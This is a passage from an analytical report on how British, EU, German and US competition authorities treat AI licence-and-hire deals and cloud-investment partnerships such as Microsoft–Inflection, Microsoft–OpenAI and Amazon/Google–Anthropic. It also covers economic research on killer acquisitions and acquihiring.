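Inflection's UK sales were too small for the turnover test, so the CMA used the 25% share-of-supply test. It looked at the supply of chatbots and measured shares by visits to their websites in February 2024, the month before the deal. Microsoft objected that the employees it had hired had no share of supply, since Pi and its users had stayed with Inflection. It also said that the web data left out mobile apps and chatbots built into other software. The CMA replied that it has wide discretion over the measure and that Pi's visits just before the deal best showed the strength of what Microsoft had taken over.

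The combined share was 60% to 70%, but nearly all of it was ChatGPT's. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had less than 5%. The deal met the CMA's threshold only because the CMA treated OpenAI's products as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI. A technology company with a small chatbot and no such partner could have made the same deal without meeting the test. Britain has since added the hybrid test, and Microsoft could probably meet that test's 33% requirement through its share of an unrelated market, such as desktop operating systems.

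### Why the CMA cleared the deal

After establishing its power to review the deal, the CMA found no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition in consumer chatbots or in foundation models, the general-purpose models on which chatbots run.

Most of the evidence suggested that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was a weak competitor. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots in the web data, far behind the ninth. Between January and April 2024 its share of visits hardly moved, while many rivals grew. The CMA recognised that such figures are a poor guide in a market where companies constantly launch new products, so it also checked whether rivals paid attention to Inflection. Microsoft's internal documents mentioned Inflection only occasionally, and the CMA found no sign that Microsoft had reacted to its plans. Several competitors told the CMA that they did not know Inflection well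 enough to comment.

Inflection's selling point was emotional intelligence, and it had trained Pi to be a supportive companion as well as an accurate one. Some competitors thought this quality would become more important. Others said that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.AI already had similar qualities, and nobody had an objective way to measure them. Inflection's models scored close to the leaders on common benchmarks, but one competitor pointed out that Inflection had published only a limited set of results and that newer models had since matched or beaten them.

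Inflection had barely begun to sell its foundation models to businesses. None of the potential customers the CMA spoke to identified anything that made Inflection's offer stand out, and one said that rivals could provide comparable features.

Two competitors named Inflection's engineers and leaders as its main advantage, and the CMA accepted that the team was talented. The team could be valuable enough to count as an enterprise without being important enough for its loss to matter, because an enterprise needs no minimum size and a good team can be one of many. The CMA thought Inflection would probably not have grown into a serious rival, given the trouble it was already having. That prediction rested partly on evidence from competitors who had never followed Inflection closely.

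The decision contains the most detailed official reasoning on a licence-and-hire deal, but it is limited as a precedent. It came from a first-phase review, in which the CMA only had to believe that it "is or may be" the case that a merger had occurred. Microsoft had little reason to appeal against a decision that cleared its deal, so no tribunal has tested the reasoning.

On the same reasoning, Nvidia's deal with Groq would very probably count as a merger in Britain if it met one of the size tests, because it gives Nvidia a licence and about 90% of Groq's staff. The Poolside deal might count too, even though the founders are staying, because the CMA focused on the people who develop the product. Covariant, where Amazon hired the founders and about a quarter of the staff, is harder to classify. Part of a business's activities can be an enterprise, so the CMA would need to know whether that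 quarter could carry on a particular line of work without the rest. The question may no longer matter in practice for Groq, since the CMA's usual four-month limit ran out in the spring of 2026.

### Brussels: a concentration that nobody could refer

Under EU merger law, a buyer can gain control by purchasing shares or assets, "by contract or by any other means", which could cover a licence and a set of job offers. But the buyer must gain control of a company or part of one, which the Commission's guidance describes as a business with a market presence and its own identifiable turnover. Under the same guidance, licences without other assets count only if they are exclusive, at least in some territory, and the sales transfer with them. A non-exclusive licence alone therefore does not qualify under EU law, much as under US law, so any claim to jurisdiction has to rest on the staff hired.

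Olivier Guersent, who headed the Commission's competition department until 2025, argued that it can, because staff are assets and a buyer that takes on a start-up's workforce therefore acquires something that merger law covers. Staff, unlike machines, can resign, and Microsoft could not have stopped a former Inflection engineer from leaving for Google the following month. But programmers can also quit after an ordinary takeover of a software company, and nobody thinks that this stops the takeover from being a merger.

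The Commission took a similar view of Inflection. It said on 18 September 2024 that the deal included all the assets necessary to transfer Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots to Microsoft (statement reproduced in IEU Monitoring, 2024). The remaining company was switching to building AI tools for businesses. The Commission concluded that the deal was a "structural change in the market that amounts to a concentration" (The Star, *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says*, 2024).

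The Next Web, writing about Groq two years later, suggested that such deals do not obviously fall within EU review because neither a licence nor a recruitment drive is a concentration on its own. That is probably right about each separately, but the Commission had looked at the two together. Its view has limits as a precedent because it appeared in a press statement about a case the Commission was closing, and Microsoft never had a decision to challenge.

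The Commission had to close the case because of a judgment on Illumina's purchase of Grail. Illumina is an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, and Grail was developing a blood test to detect cancer early. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal fell below the EU thresholds and no member state could review it under national law. In 2021 the Commission nevertheless accepted a request from France, joined by other states, to review the deal under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, and it later prohibited the deal. On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state cannot refer a deal that it has no power to review itself, and that the Commission was not allowed to encourage such requests.

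Inflection was in almost the same position. The deal fell below the EU thresholds, and the companies had not notified it in any member state. In July 2024 the Commission decided that the deal met all the criteria for a referral and invited national authorities to refer it. Seven did, and the Commission had until 19 September to decide whether to take the case. After the judgment all seven withdrew, so on 18 September the Commission announced that it would take no decision.

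The Commission can still encourage member states to refer deals built around hiring under Article 22, provided those states can review the deals under their own law. Some states, including Italy, have a call-in power that lets them review deals below their normal thresholds. Italy used it in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software start-up, and the Commission cleared the deal. Other states have no such power. The Dutch authority, the ACM, withdrew a referral request after the judgment and pointed out that deals below its thresholds can still harm consumers, for instance when a dominant business buys a smaller, rising competitor. Whether the Commission can review the next licence-and-hire deal may therefore depend on which countries the start-up has customers in.

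### Germany: a merger with too few users

Once the European Commission was no longer handling the case, Germany's Federal Cartel Office, the Bundeskartellamt, had to decide whether to review the deal. According to LexBlog, it had to determine whether the transaction was a concentration under German law and whether it met the transaction value threshold. Germany introduced that threshold to cover expensive purchases of companies with little revenue. The buyer must be paying more than €400 million, and the target must have substantial operations in Germany.

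The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (29 November 2024) reports the authority's review of Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and Inflection's shareholders. The authority found that taking on the workforce, together with the terms for using Inflection's main intellectual property, was a de facto takeover and so a merger. The price was above €400 million, but the authority dropped the case because Inflection's chatbot Pi had too few users in Germany for Inflection to have substantial operations there.

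The head of the authority, Andreas Mundt, said that these deals are ultimately about transferring a company's "competitive potential" to the buyer. This is a broader idea than the CMA's economic continuity. Even if nothing of the old business carried on, which was one of Microsoft's arguments in London, a team that moved to a new project could bring its competitive potential with it. But Mundt's remark only accompanied a press release, and the authority did not need to test how far the idea goes. Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) states the finding more cautiously, saying that hiring another business's team may fall under German merger control in certain circumstances.

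In Britain, Pi's few per cent of chatbot visits were enough for merger law to apply because the CMA added them to ChatGPT's. The German authority looked only at Inflection's business in Germany, which was too small. The price of the Groq deal would be high enough in Germany, but the authority would still need to establish how much business Groq had there before the deal.

### Workers can leave, and the seller can carry on

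Companies can reply that engineers may work where they like, and that a seller which keeps its technology is free to compete. Microsoft made both arguments to the CMA, and Nvidia could make them about its deal with Groq.

The freedom to change jobs deserves weight because it raises pay and spreads ideas between companies. If engineers needed an authority's permission to leave as a group, those with the best offers would lose out, and so might start-ups that want to hire them from large companies. The FTC has a particular reason to be careful, because it has spent years opposing non-compete clauses, and the law firm Proskauer sees the agency's interest in these deals as part of a wider strategy on labour.

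In these deals, however, the buyer pays the company as well as hiring its staff. Microsoft negotiated with Inflection and paid it for a waiver before hiring its people. Nvidia paid Groq, and Groq's shareholders got most of the money. If the engineers were free to leave anyway, the buyer must have been paying for something else. Part of that is protection against trade-secret claims, which a buyer would sensibly pay for. But Groq's existing technology accounted for only a small part of what Nvidia paid. The rest seems to be a price for the team, paid to the same people who would have been paid in a takeover. An authority can use that payment to distinguish these deals from ordinary recruitment, because an employer that loses engineers to better offers isn't normally paid for them.

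The seller remains free to compete on paper, but its ability to do so in practice varies widely. Inflection kept Pi running, but in August 2024, five months after the deal, it announced a limit on how much free users could send, to reduce the strain on its chips while it built up its business for corporate customers. The Next Web reports that Groq has been raising $650 million to rebuild. Torys describes the start-ups left behind as often hollowed out, without the people or leadership to compete, but that doesn't fit every case. Investors valued the remaining Groq at $3.5 billion, which is about half its valuation before the deal but still far more than an empty shell would be worth. The argument that the seller can still compete is much more convincing at Covariant, where most of the staff stayed.

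The reply helps a company a lot under the American notification rules, because they depend on what legally passed from seller to buyer. To get past that, the government would have to prove that the purpose was to avoid the rules. The British and German authorities started from what the buyer had gained, and they found that Microsoft had carried out a merger despite the reply. The CMA did not have to show that Microsoft was trying to avoid anything.

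## When does a cloud investment amount to control of an AI developer?

In the licence-and-hire cases, authorities had to decide whether a team and a licence made up a business. In a cloud investment partnership, both businesses clearly continue to exist, but it is hard to judge how far one can direct the other. By early 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, had been its only cloud supplier for years and held an exclusive licence to most of its technology, but it could not appoint any of OpenAI's directors.

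### What the contracts contain

Investors in these partnerships seldom receive ordinary shares with votes. Amazon invested its first $4 billion in Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Those shares carry no votes, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Microsoft instead acquired a right to part of OpenAI's profits, capped at a multiple of its investment. Any profit above the cap was to go to the non-profit that ran OpenAI, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

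A cloud provider can invest without cash by giving a developer credit that can be spent only on the provider's services, and chip companies can do something similar. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an agreement under which the chip maker Broadcom provides no cash but accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of quarterly rent on equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying.

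In return, the investor gets a customer for its cloud and usually rights to the developer's models, which may be exclusive. Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models, but its rights are non-exclusive and Google sells Claude too. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology was exclusive, although OpenAI kept the same rights for itself and held back some technology related to artificial general intelligence.

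Exclusivity and consent terms matter most for control. OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and its contract contained consent provisions whose details the CMA kept confidential. Amazon and Google obtained a weaker right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. According to the CMA's summary of its decision, Amazon also had a right to hear first about any potential change of control over Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. This right gives Amazon no say in how Anthropic runs its business, but it might deter other bidders, who would expect a counteroffer.

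Board seats are less common than one might expect from the size of the investments. Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI let it appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's non-profit, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement removed that right.

### Following Amazon's money

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by 30 June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). It bought $8 billion of convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares in the spring of 2026. Another $15 billion remained available under a financing facility.

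Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). It pays only as Amazon delivers the capacity (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Amazon therefore gets back at least part of its investment as revenue from Anthropic.

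If Anthropic spent all of Amazon's investment on Amazon's cloud, including the $15 billion it has not yet drawn, that would cover $33 billion, or 30%, of the commitment. The other $77 billion would have to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors. The frequent criticism that a cloud provider is paying itself in these deals was closer to the truth in the early years than it is now.

Some of Anthropic's customers also pay through Amazon. Many businesses buy Claude through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, and the cloud provider keeps a fee. According to Lichtenberg, such sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. When a business buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon passes on the payment minus its fee, and Anthropic spends some of that money on Amazon's servers.

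Amazon also profits from the rise in Anthropic's value. Amazon's private investments gained $62.9 billion over the first three quarters of 2026, and Lichtenberg attributes most of that gain to Anthropic.

Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand by the autumn of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It could probably do without Amazon's money more easily than Amazon's chips, so any influence Amazon now has over Anthropic is more likely to come from the supply contract than from the investment.

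### Why an American filing can wait, perhaps for ever

For shares in a corporation, the HSR Act's filing duty depends on voting securities, which let the holder vote for directors now. A convertible note gives no vote, so an investor can buy billions of dollars' worth without filing. The duty arises only when the investor converts the notes into voting shares, and only if the resulting holding is large enough. By then the developer may have spent the money, and the computing contract may be years old.

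Amazon's Anthropic notes convert into Class N shares, which have no votes. These generally become voting shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its stock market listing. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon would hold 23.6% of the company if it converted all its notes. On these terms, Amazon could convert them without filing for merger review because it would acquire no votes. A buyer of the shares might have to file instead.

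Profit shares fall under a different rule. An interest in an unincorporated company, such as the one Microsoft held in OpenAI, generally requires a filing only if it gives the investor at least half of the profits, or at least half of the assets if the company is wound up.

The FTC and the Justice Department's March 2026 warning about convertible securities concerned deals that eliminate a competitor, and Anthropic does not seem to fit that description. Another part of the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* is more relevant. Investors need not report voting stakes of up to 10% that they hold "solely for the purpose of investment". The agencies are considering whether to state that this exemption does not cover an investor that uses its shares to influence a company's competitive decisions. But Amazon would not need the exemption,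 because its shares have no votes.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock, and the Supreme Court held in 1967 that a buyer can violate it without gaining control. An American court would mainly ask how the stake affected competition. In Britain and the EU, by contrast, an authority has to establish some degree of control before it can consider a deal's effect on competition.

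### Three levels of control in Britain

British merger law recognises two levels of control above material influence. An investor has de facto control when it can determine a company's commercial policy, not just affect it, even without a majority of the votes. It has legal control when it holds a controlling interest, normally more than half of the votes.

An investor that moves up a level creates a new merger, which the CMA can review. Because the levels are broad, an investor can gain considerable influence without reaching the next one, and so without creating a new merger. Material influence ranges from a modest hold over a company to one just short of control, and the CMA accepts that there is no "bright line" at the top of that range.

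The CMA looks at votes, board seats and anything else that might give an investor leverage, such as a supply contract or a loan with unusually strong conditions. In AI cases it asks whether the developer depends on the investor so heavily that the investor can steer its policy. The law firm Weil traces this approach to the CMA's decision on Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. An exclusive computing contract that locks the developer in could give an investor that power, as could terms that restrict how the developer sells its technology.

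### Microsoft and OpenAI: influence short of control

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him, then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do so. By 21 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, with a largely new board. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had played an important part in this and might now control OpenAI, and opened an investigation in December.

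It was too late for the CMA to review Microsoft's original investment in OpenAI. The CMA believed that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in Britain and the CMA saw no reason to investigate. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new agreement to invest another $10 billion. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because it thought Microsoft's level of control had not changed. By the end of 2023, the CMA could act only if Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control.

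Microsoft therefore lost nothing in this case when it acknowledged in May 2024 that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had such influence. In September 2024 it made a new submission about Microsoft's leverage over five inputs critical to OpenAI's business, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used it. The CMA withheld most of the details. By then OpenAI had its own reasons to stress Microsoft's power, since it was seeking looser terms and planning a restructuring in which Microsoft had a say.

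The CMA found that Microsoft's investment gave it mostly the formal rights of an ordinary financial investor, but internal documents showed regular contact between senior managers. The CMA also found that Microsoft had sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence.

Altman's return was weaker evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI than the sequence of events suggested. The board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of his dismissal, and Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors afterwards. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Since then, OpenAI's non-profit had expanded its board from four members to ten, most of them independent. OpenAI had also raised $6.6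 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, so it depended less on Microsoft for money.

Computing power gave Microsoft a stronger hold over OpenAI, because OpenAI's demand was growing rapidly and it could not turn to another cloud. The CMA found that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used rival clouds. In January 2025, however, Microsoft gave up exclusivity over most new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft remained the only supplier for the service that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI also announced Stargate, a data-centre project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that had an initial investment of $100 billion.

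The evidence on commercial rights was mixed. In 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI made a deal with Apple, but Microsoft seems to have been content with it. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said was aimed directly at Microsoft's business customers.

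The CMA concluded on 5 March 2025 that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. It found no change of control, so the partnership did not qualify for review. The CMA had evidence that Microsoft could obstruct OpenAI's plans, but that ability did not amount to control of the company.

The law firm Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?* infers that companies can defend themselves with concrete examples of the developer acting against the investor's interests. OpenAI's deal with Apple is weak evidence of its independence if Microsoft did not mind the deal. ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's search for other computing suppliers are better evidence, because Microsoft had something to lose from both.

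The timing also helped Microsoft. The CMA relied particularly on recent changes that reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, and Microsoft had announced the most important of them only six weeks before the decision. The result might have been different under the 2023 terms. Macfarlanes suggests that the companies may have changed some terms in response to the investigation. If so, the investigation led to a looser partnership, which the CMA had no power to order. If the companies tightened the terms again and this gave Microsoft de facto control, the CMA would have a new merger to review.

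Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, warned against reading the decision as a "clean bill of health" on competition, according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. The campaign group Foxglove thought government pressure to promote growth had "defanged" the CMA, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal*. The government did press the CMA, but the CMA's published reasoning does not depend on that pressure. The European Commission had already decided in 2024 that the partnership fell outside its merger rules, because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

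### The other three British cases

The CMA closed its cases on three other partnerships in 2024 because it lacked jurisdiction, though not always for the same reason.

| Partnership | Decision | Did the investor have material influence? | Why the CMA could not review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024 | No | No change of control |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Left open | Too little business in Britain |
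| Google–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | No change of control |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | No move up to de facto control |

Amazon's case is the least useful as a precedent because the CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold then in force, and the CMA found no measure of the two companies' combined share of supply that reached 25%. It did say that computing contracts, distribution agreements and consultation rights like Amazon's could in principle contribute to a finding of material influence.

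The CMA decided Google's case on the question of influence. Google held non-voting shares and notes that could convert only into more non-voting shares. It had no right to a board seat, and its computing and distribution agreements with Anthropic were non-exclusive. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) accepts that consultation rights could be a means of influencing a company's policy, but other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights, so Google's were not unusual. The CMA also searched a large volume of internal documents for less obvious forms of influence and found none.

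Some lawyers objected to how the CMA had brought the Google case. Google's 2023 investments were public, but the CMA first wrote to the company in June 2024, long after the usual four-month limit. It relied on an unpublished side letter, which contained the consultation rights and which Google and Anthropic had last revised in August 2024. Weil warns that any confidential amendment to a partnership could restart the four-month period. That is awkward for companies, but otherwise they could announce an investment and hide the terms that give them influence until the limit had passed.

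### The FTC's study of the contracts

The FTC collected information about the partnerships without bringing a merger case. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it compel companies to answer questions about their business even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company. FTC staff used the answers, which ran to September 2024, to write *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

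The staff found that the cloud providers had received significant equity and rights to revenue, and that the contracts left open the possibility of full takeovers later. The providers had also obtained consultation, control and exclusivity rights, to varying degrees. The developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". This limits what a provider can lose, since some of its money returns as sales even if the developer fails.

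Developers also received discounted computing power, and providers could obtain intellectual property as well as data on the models' performance and the developer's finances. Some agreements let the companies place engineers in each other's offices, and some partners planned to design chips together. A provider that builds its own models could learn a great deal this way without a vote or board seat, and a test based on control would largely fail to cover this.

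The staff listed three areas to watch. The partnerships could affect other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for a developer to switch cloud providers, and give providers sensitive information that their rivals lack.

The factual findings are valuable because they come from confidential contracts. However, the staff combined or anonymised many details to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which partnership contained which term. The staff did no legal or economic analysis of the partnerships and said they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law.

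Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, was more definite, saying in the agency's announcement that the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became chair days later, supported the report only in part. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he emphasised that AI could drive innovation, economic growth and productivity. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined his statement and also wrote her own.

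The split was not the usual one between supporters and opponents of tough enforcement. In *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs read both statements as consistent with the Republican commissioners' calls for more action against the largest technology companies, and expected the new leadership to follow up on the FTC report's observations. Under Ferguson, the FTC has since questioned the use of convertible securities, but it has not brought a public case against any of the three partnerships.

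### The partnerships by December 2026

When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, its for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit kept the power to appoint the board, and Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%. Under the terms the two companies announced, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity.

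Under the new terms, de facto control by Microsoft looks less likely than it did in 2023. A stake above a quarter normally points towards material influence, but Microsoft already had that. Losing the right of first refusal weakens what had been its strongest source of influence, even though OpenAI has promised to be a very large customer.

Anthropic's partnerships have grown much faster. When the company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting stock. Amazon's notes can convert only while its stake is at or below 12%. Its total holding is already larger than that, so the cap presumably counts shares on a different basis. The cap is a weak limit because Amazon may waive it, although it chose not to for the listing.

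Amazon's early notes convert very cheaply, at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share depending on the year Amazon bought them, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026). *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) values the 1.84 billion shares that the notes represent at about $152.8 billion.

Chip and cloud companies that invested later paid the full listing price. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC together bought $26 billion of non-voting stock, with Google and Nvidia buying $10 billion each. Nvidia's purchase amounts to less than 1% of Anthropic, so any influence Nvidia has there comes from selling chips.

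The supply contracts are larger than the investments. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, in addition to the $110 billion for Amazon. The three commitments total about $276 billion, roughly a third of the approximately $800 billion Mowshowitz counts across all of Anthropic's compute contracts. Some of the investment is also conditional. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, Rijo reports, and Amazon's funding depends partly on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes. The published contracts omit the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how much pressure these conditions put on Anthropic.

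No investor comes close to formal control of Anthropic. Its seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and notes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

Anthropic nonetheless warns in its prospectus that cloud providers might prioritize their own computing needs or those of Anthropic's competitors in which they have invested, and might use what they learn about Anthropic to compete with it. The prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distributors and competitors all at once. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show that any of this has happened. But it closely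 matches concerns that FTC staff had raised nearly two years earlier. Khan told Axios in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

If the CMA looked at Amazon and Anthropic again, the size tests would probably no longer prevent a review. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Even if only 1% of that came from Britain, a year of British sales at that rate would exceed the current £100 million threshold. The CMA could consider only changes that fall within its time limit, and it would have to decide whether Amazon has material influence over Anthropic, which it left open in 2024.

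Amazon's large stake in Anthropic, its computing contract and its share of Anthropic's distribution all suggest material influence. But Amazon has no votes, the founders are firmly in charge, and Anthropic has plenty of cash. Anthropic also buys computing from two other large cloud providers, which OpenAI could not do in 2023. Its spending commitments make it expensive to leave any of the three, but it could turn to the other two if Amazon threatened to hold back capacity.

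British merger law combines the influence of separate investors only if they act together. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with one another, and nobody has shown that they coordinate over Anthropic. A developer could therefore depend heavily on three of its competitors without any one of them having enough influence for the CMA to review.

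## Do these deals harm competition?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have ways to hurt Anthropic, and Nvidia now employs most of Groq's engineers, but these facts don't show that customers will end up with worse or more expensive AI. Lawyers call an account of how a deal could damage competition a "theory of harm", and four come up repeatedly for AI deals. A buyer might remove a company that would have become a rival, hire most of the few people who can build frontier systems, deny rivals computing power or models, or learn rivals' secrets. Economists have tested parts of these theories, mostly on ordinary takeovers.

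### Losing a future rival

A dominant company loses profit when a newcomer takes its customers, so to avoid that loss it may pay more for a promising start-up than anyone else would. A licence-and-hire deal harms competition in this way only if the start-up had a realistic chance of becoming a serious competitor, the deal removed that chance, and few other companies could take the start-up's place.

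American courts will consider competition from companies that sell nothing yet. NAAG cites the 2023 appeal over Illumina's purchase of Grail, in which the court accepted a market that included cancer tests still in development because their makers were competing to launch them. In an older case, the Supreme Court gave little weight to a coal producer's sales figures because the company had few uncommitted reserves left and so would compete less in future. Conversely, current sales may understate the importance of a start-up with a superb team and hardly any customers.

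The best evidence that companies buy rivals to shut them down comes from the drug industry. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2020), in *Killer Acquisitions*, followed drug projects after acquisitions. When the acquired drug overlapped with the buyer's own products, the rate of further development was 23.4% lower. The drop was concentrated in markets where the buyer faced little competition, because a new drug would threaten its profits most there. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of pharmaceutical acquisitions, about 50 a year, are "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer ends a project to prevent future competition. The published version (2021) gives the example of Questcor, which sold an expensive hormone drug, bought the American rights to a competing one and never developed it.

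Even in the drug industry, then, more than nine in ten acquisitions were not killer acquisitions. A drug is also unusually easy to kill, because a patent stops everyone else from making it. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer can shelve the team's old project, but the seller keeps its technology and the engineers can leave and start again elsewhere. Researchers can see from trial records when a drug's development stops, and they can use drug classes to tell fairly mechanically whether two products would compete. AI has no equivalent of drug classes.

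*Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) later tested for the same pattern in 1,190 start-up purchases by Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Facebook, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It compared the start-ups' patents with others in the same technical fields. After a purchase, an acquired patent gained about 1.1 citations a year from later patents, when the average patent received 0.8. Most of the gain (0.85) came from companies other than the buyer, so the technology seems to have spread. The number of new patents in a field kept growing after a deal only if more acquisitions followed there.

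This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that technology giants usually buy start-ups to suppress their innovations. It is weaker evidence about AI. Most of the start-ups held no patents, and a patent can gain citations while the number of competitors falls. The buyers may also have chosen start-ups whose patents were about to be cited more anyway, although Ederer and colleagues think the timing suggests the acquisitions had a real effect. Corradi's *Slack Acquisitions* describes a more ordinary way to lose an innovation, in which the buyer lets the start-up's research go stale without deciding to kill it.

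### Cornering scarce researchers

A company can also gain by hiring people whom its rivals need. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) models two competing firms and a start-up in an unrelated market. Each firm knows only how well the start-up's team would suit its own business. The firm that finds the start-up first may buy it even if the team would be more productive staying there, because the rival might otherwise buy it and pull ahead. A company that hoards patents can license them to the rival that would use them best, but it has no similar way to transfer employees.

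Consumers can lose when a firm buys a start-up's team to keep it from a rival, even if the start-up never competed with either firm. Banning such purchases has the most scope to help consumers when some potential buyers would use the team well and others would not. If nearly all of them would use it well, a ban mostly stops good deals. If hardly any would, poorly suited firms have little reason to hoard the team, because the rival probably has no use for it either.

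The model fits frontier AI only in part. Talent hoarding is most likely where a dominant firm faces a challenger, which seems to describe Nvidia's position in chips. But hoarding also depends on one firm finding the team before the other does, and Benkert and colleagues find much less of it when firms bid at the same time. Every large AI company already knew of Mustafa Suleyman and Jonathan Ross.

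Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024), in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, ask why a company would pay a start-up's shareholders when it could offer the staff more money. Monopsony is the buyer's version of monopoly, where an employer can hold down pay because workers have few alternatives. Suppose an engineer's work is worth 10 to her start-up and 11 to a large company. She values the start-up's atmosphere at 2, and the lowest wage either can pay is 3. If the two bid for her, the start-up keeps her with a wage of 9, because the wage and the atmosphere together match the large company's highest possible offer of 11. If the large company buys the start-up instead, it pays her 3 and pays the owners 7, the profit they would have made with her on the lowest wage. It gets work worth 11 for 10, and she ends up with 3 instead of 11. Society also loses, since her work and her enjoyment of it were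 worth 12 in total at the start-up and are worth 11 at the large company.

In this model, the purchase is profitable because it ends the bidding. A licence-and-hire deal might have a similar effect if the start-up takes a large fee and stops fighting for its staff. But the engineers still have to accept an offer, and other laboratories can make them a better one. *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025) points out that the result depends heavily on whether staff have such alternatives, and cites a Japanese survey which found that AI talent was not concentrated in a few companies. The very high pay of leading AI researchers also makes it unlikely that employers are holding down their wages, though less famous engineers may be in a weaker position.

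Defenders of the deals reply to both models that people leave. Four studies of acquired staff agree on the direction:

- Daniel Kim, using US Census data, found that 33% of acquired workers left within a year, against 12% of regular hires with similar skills (Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here’s why*).
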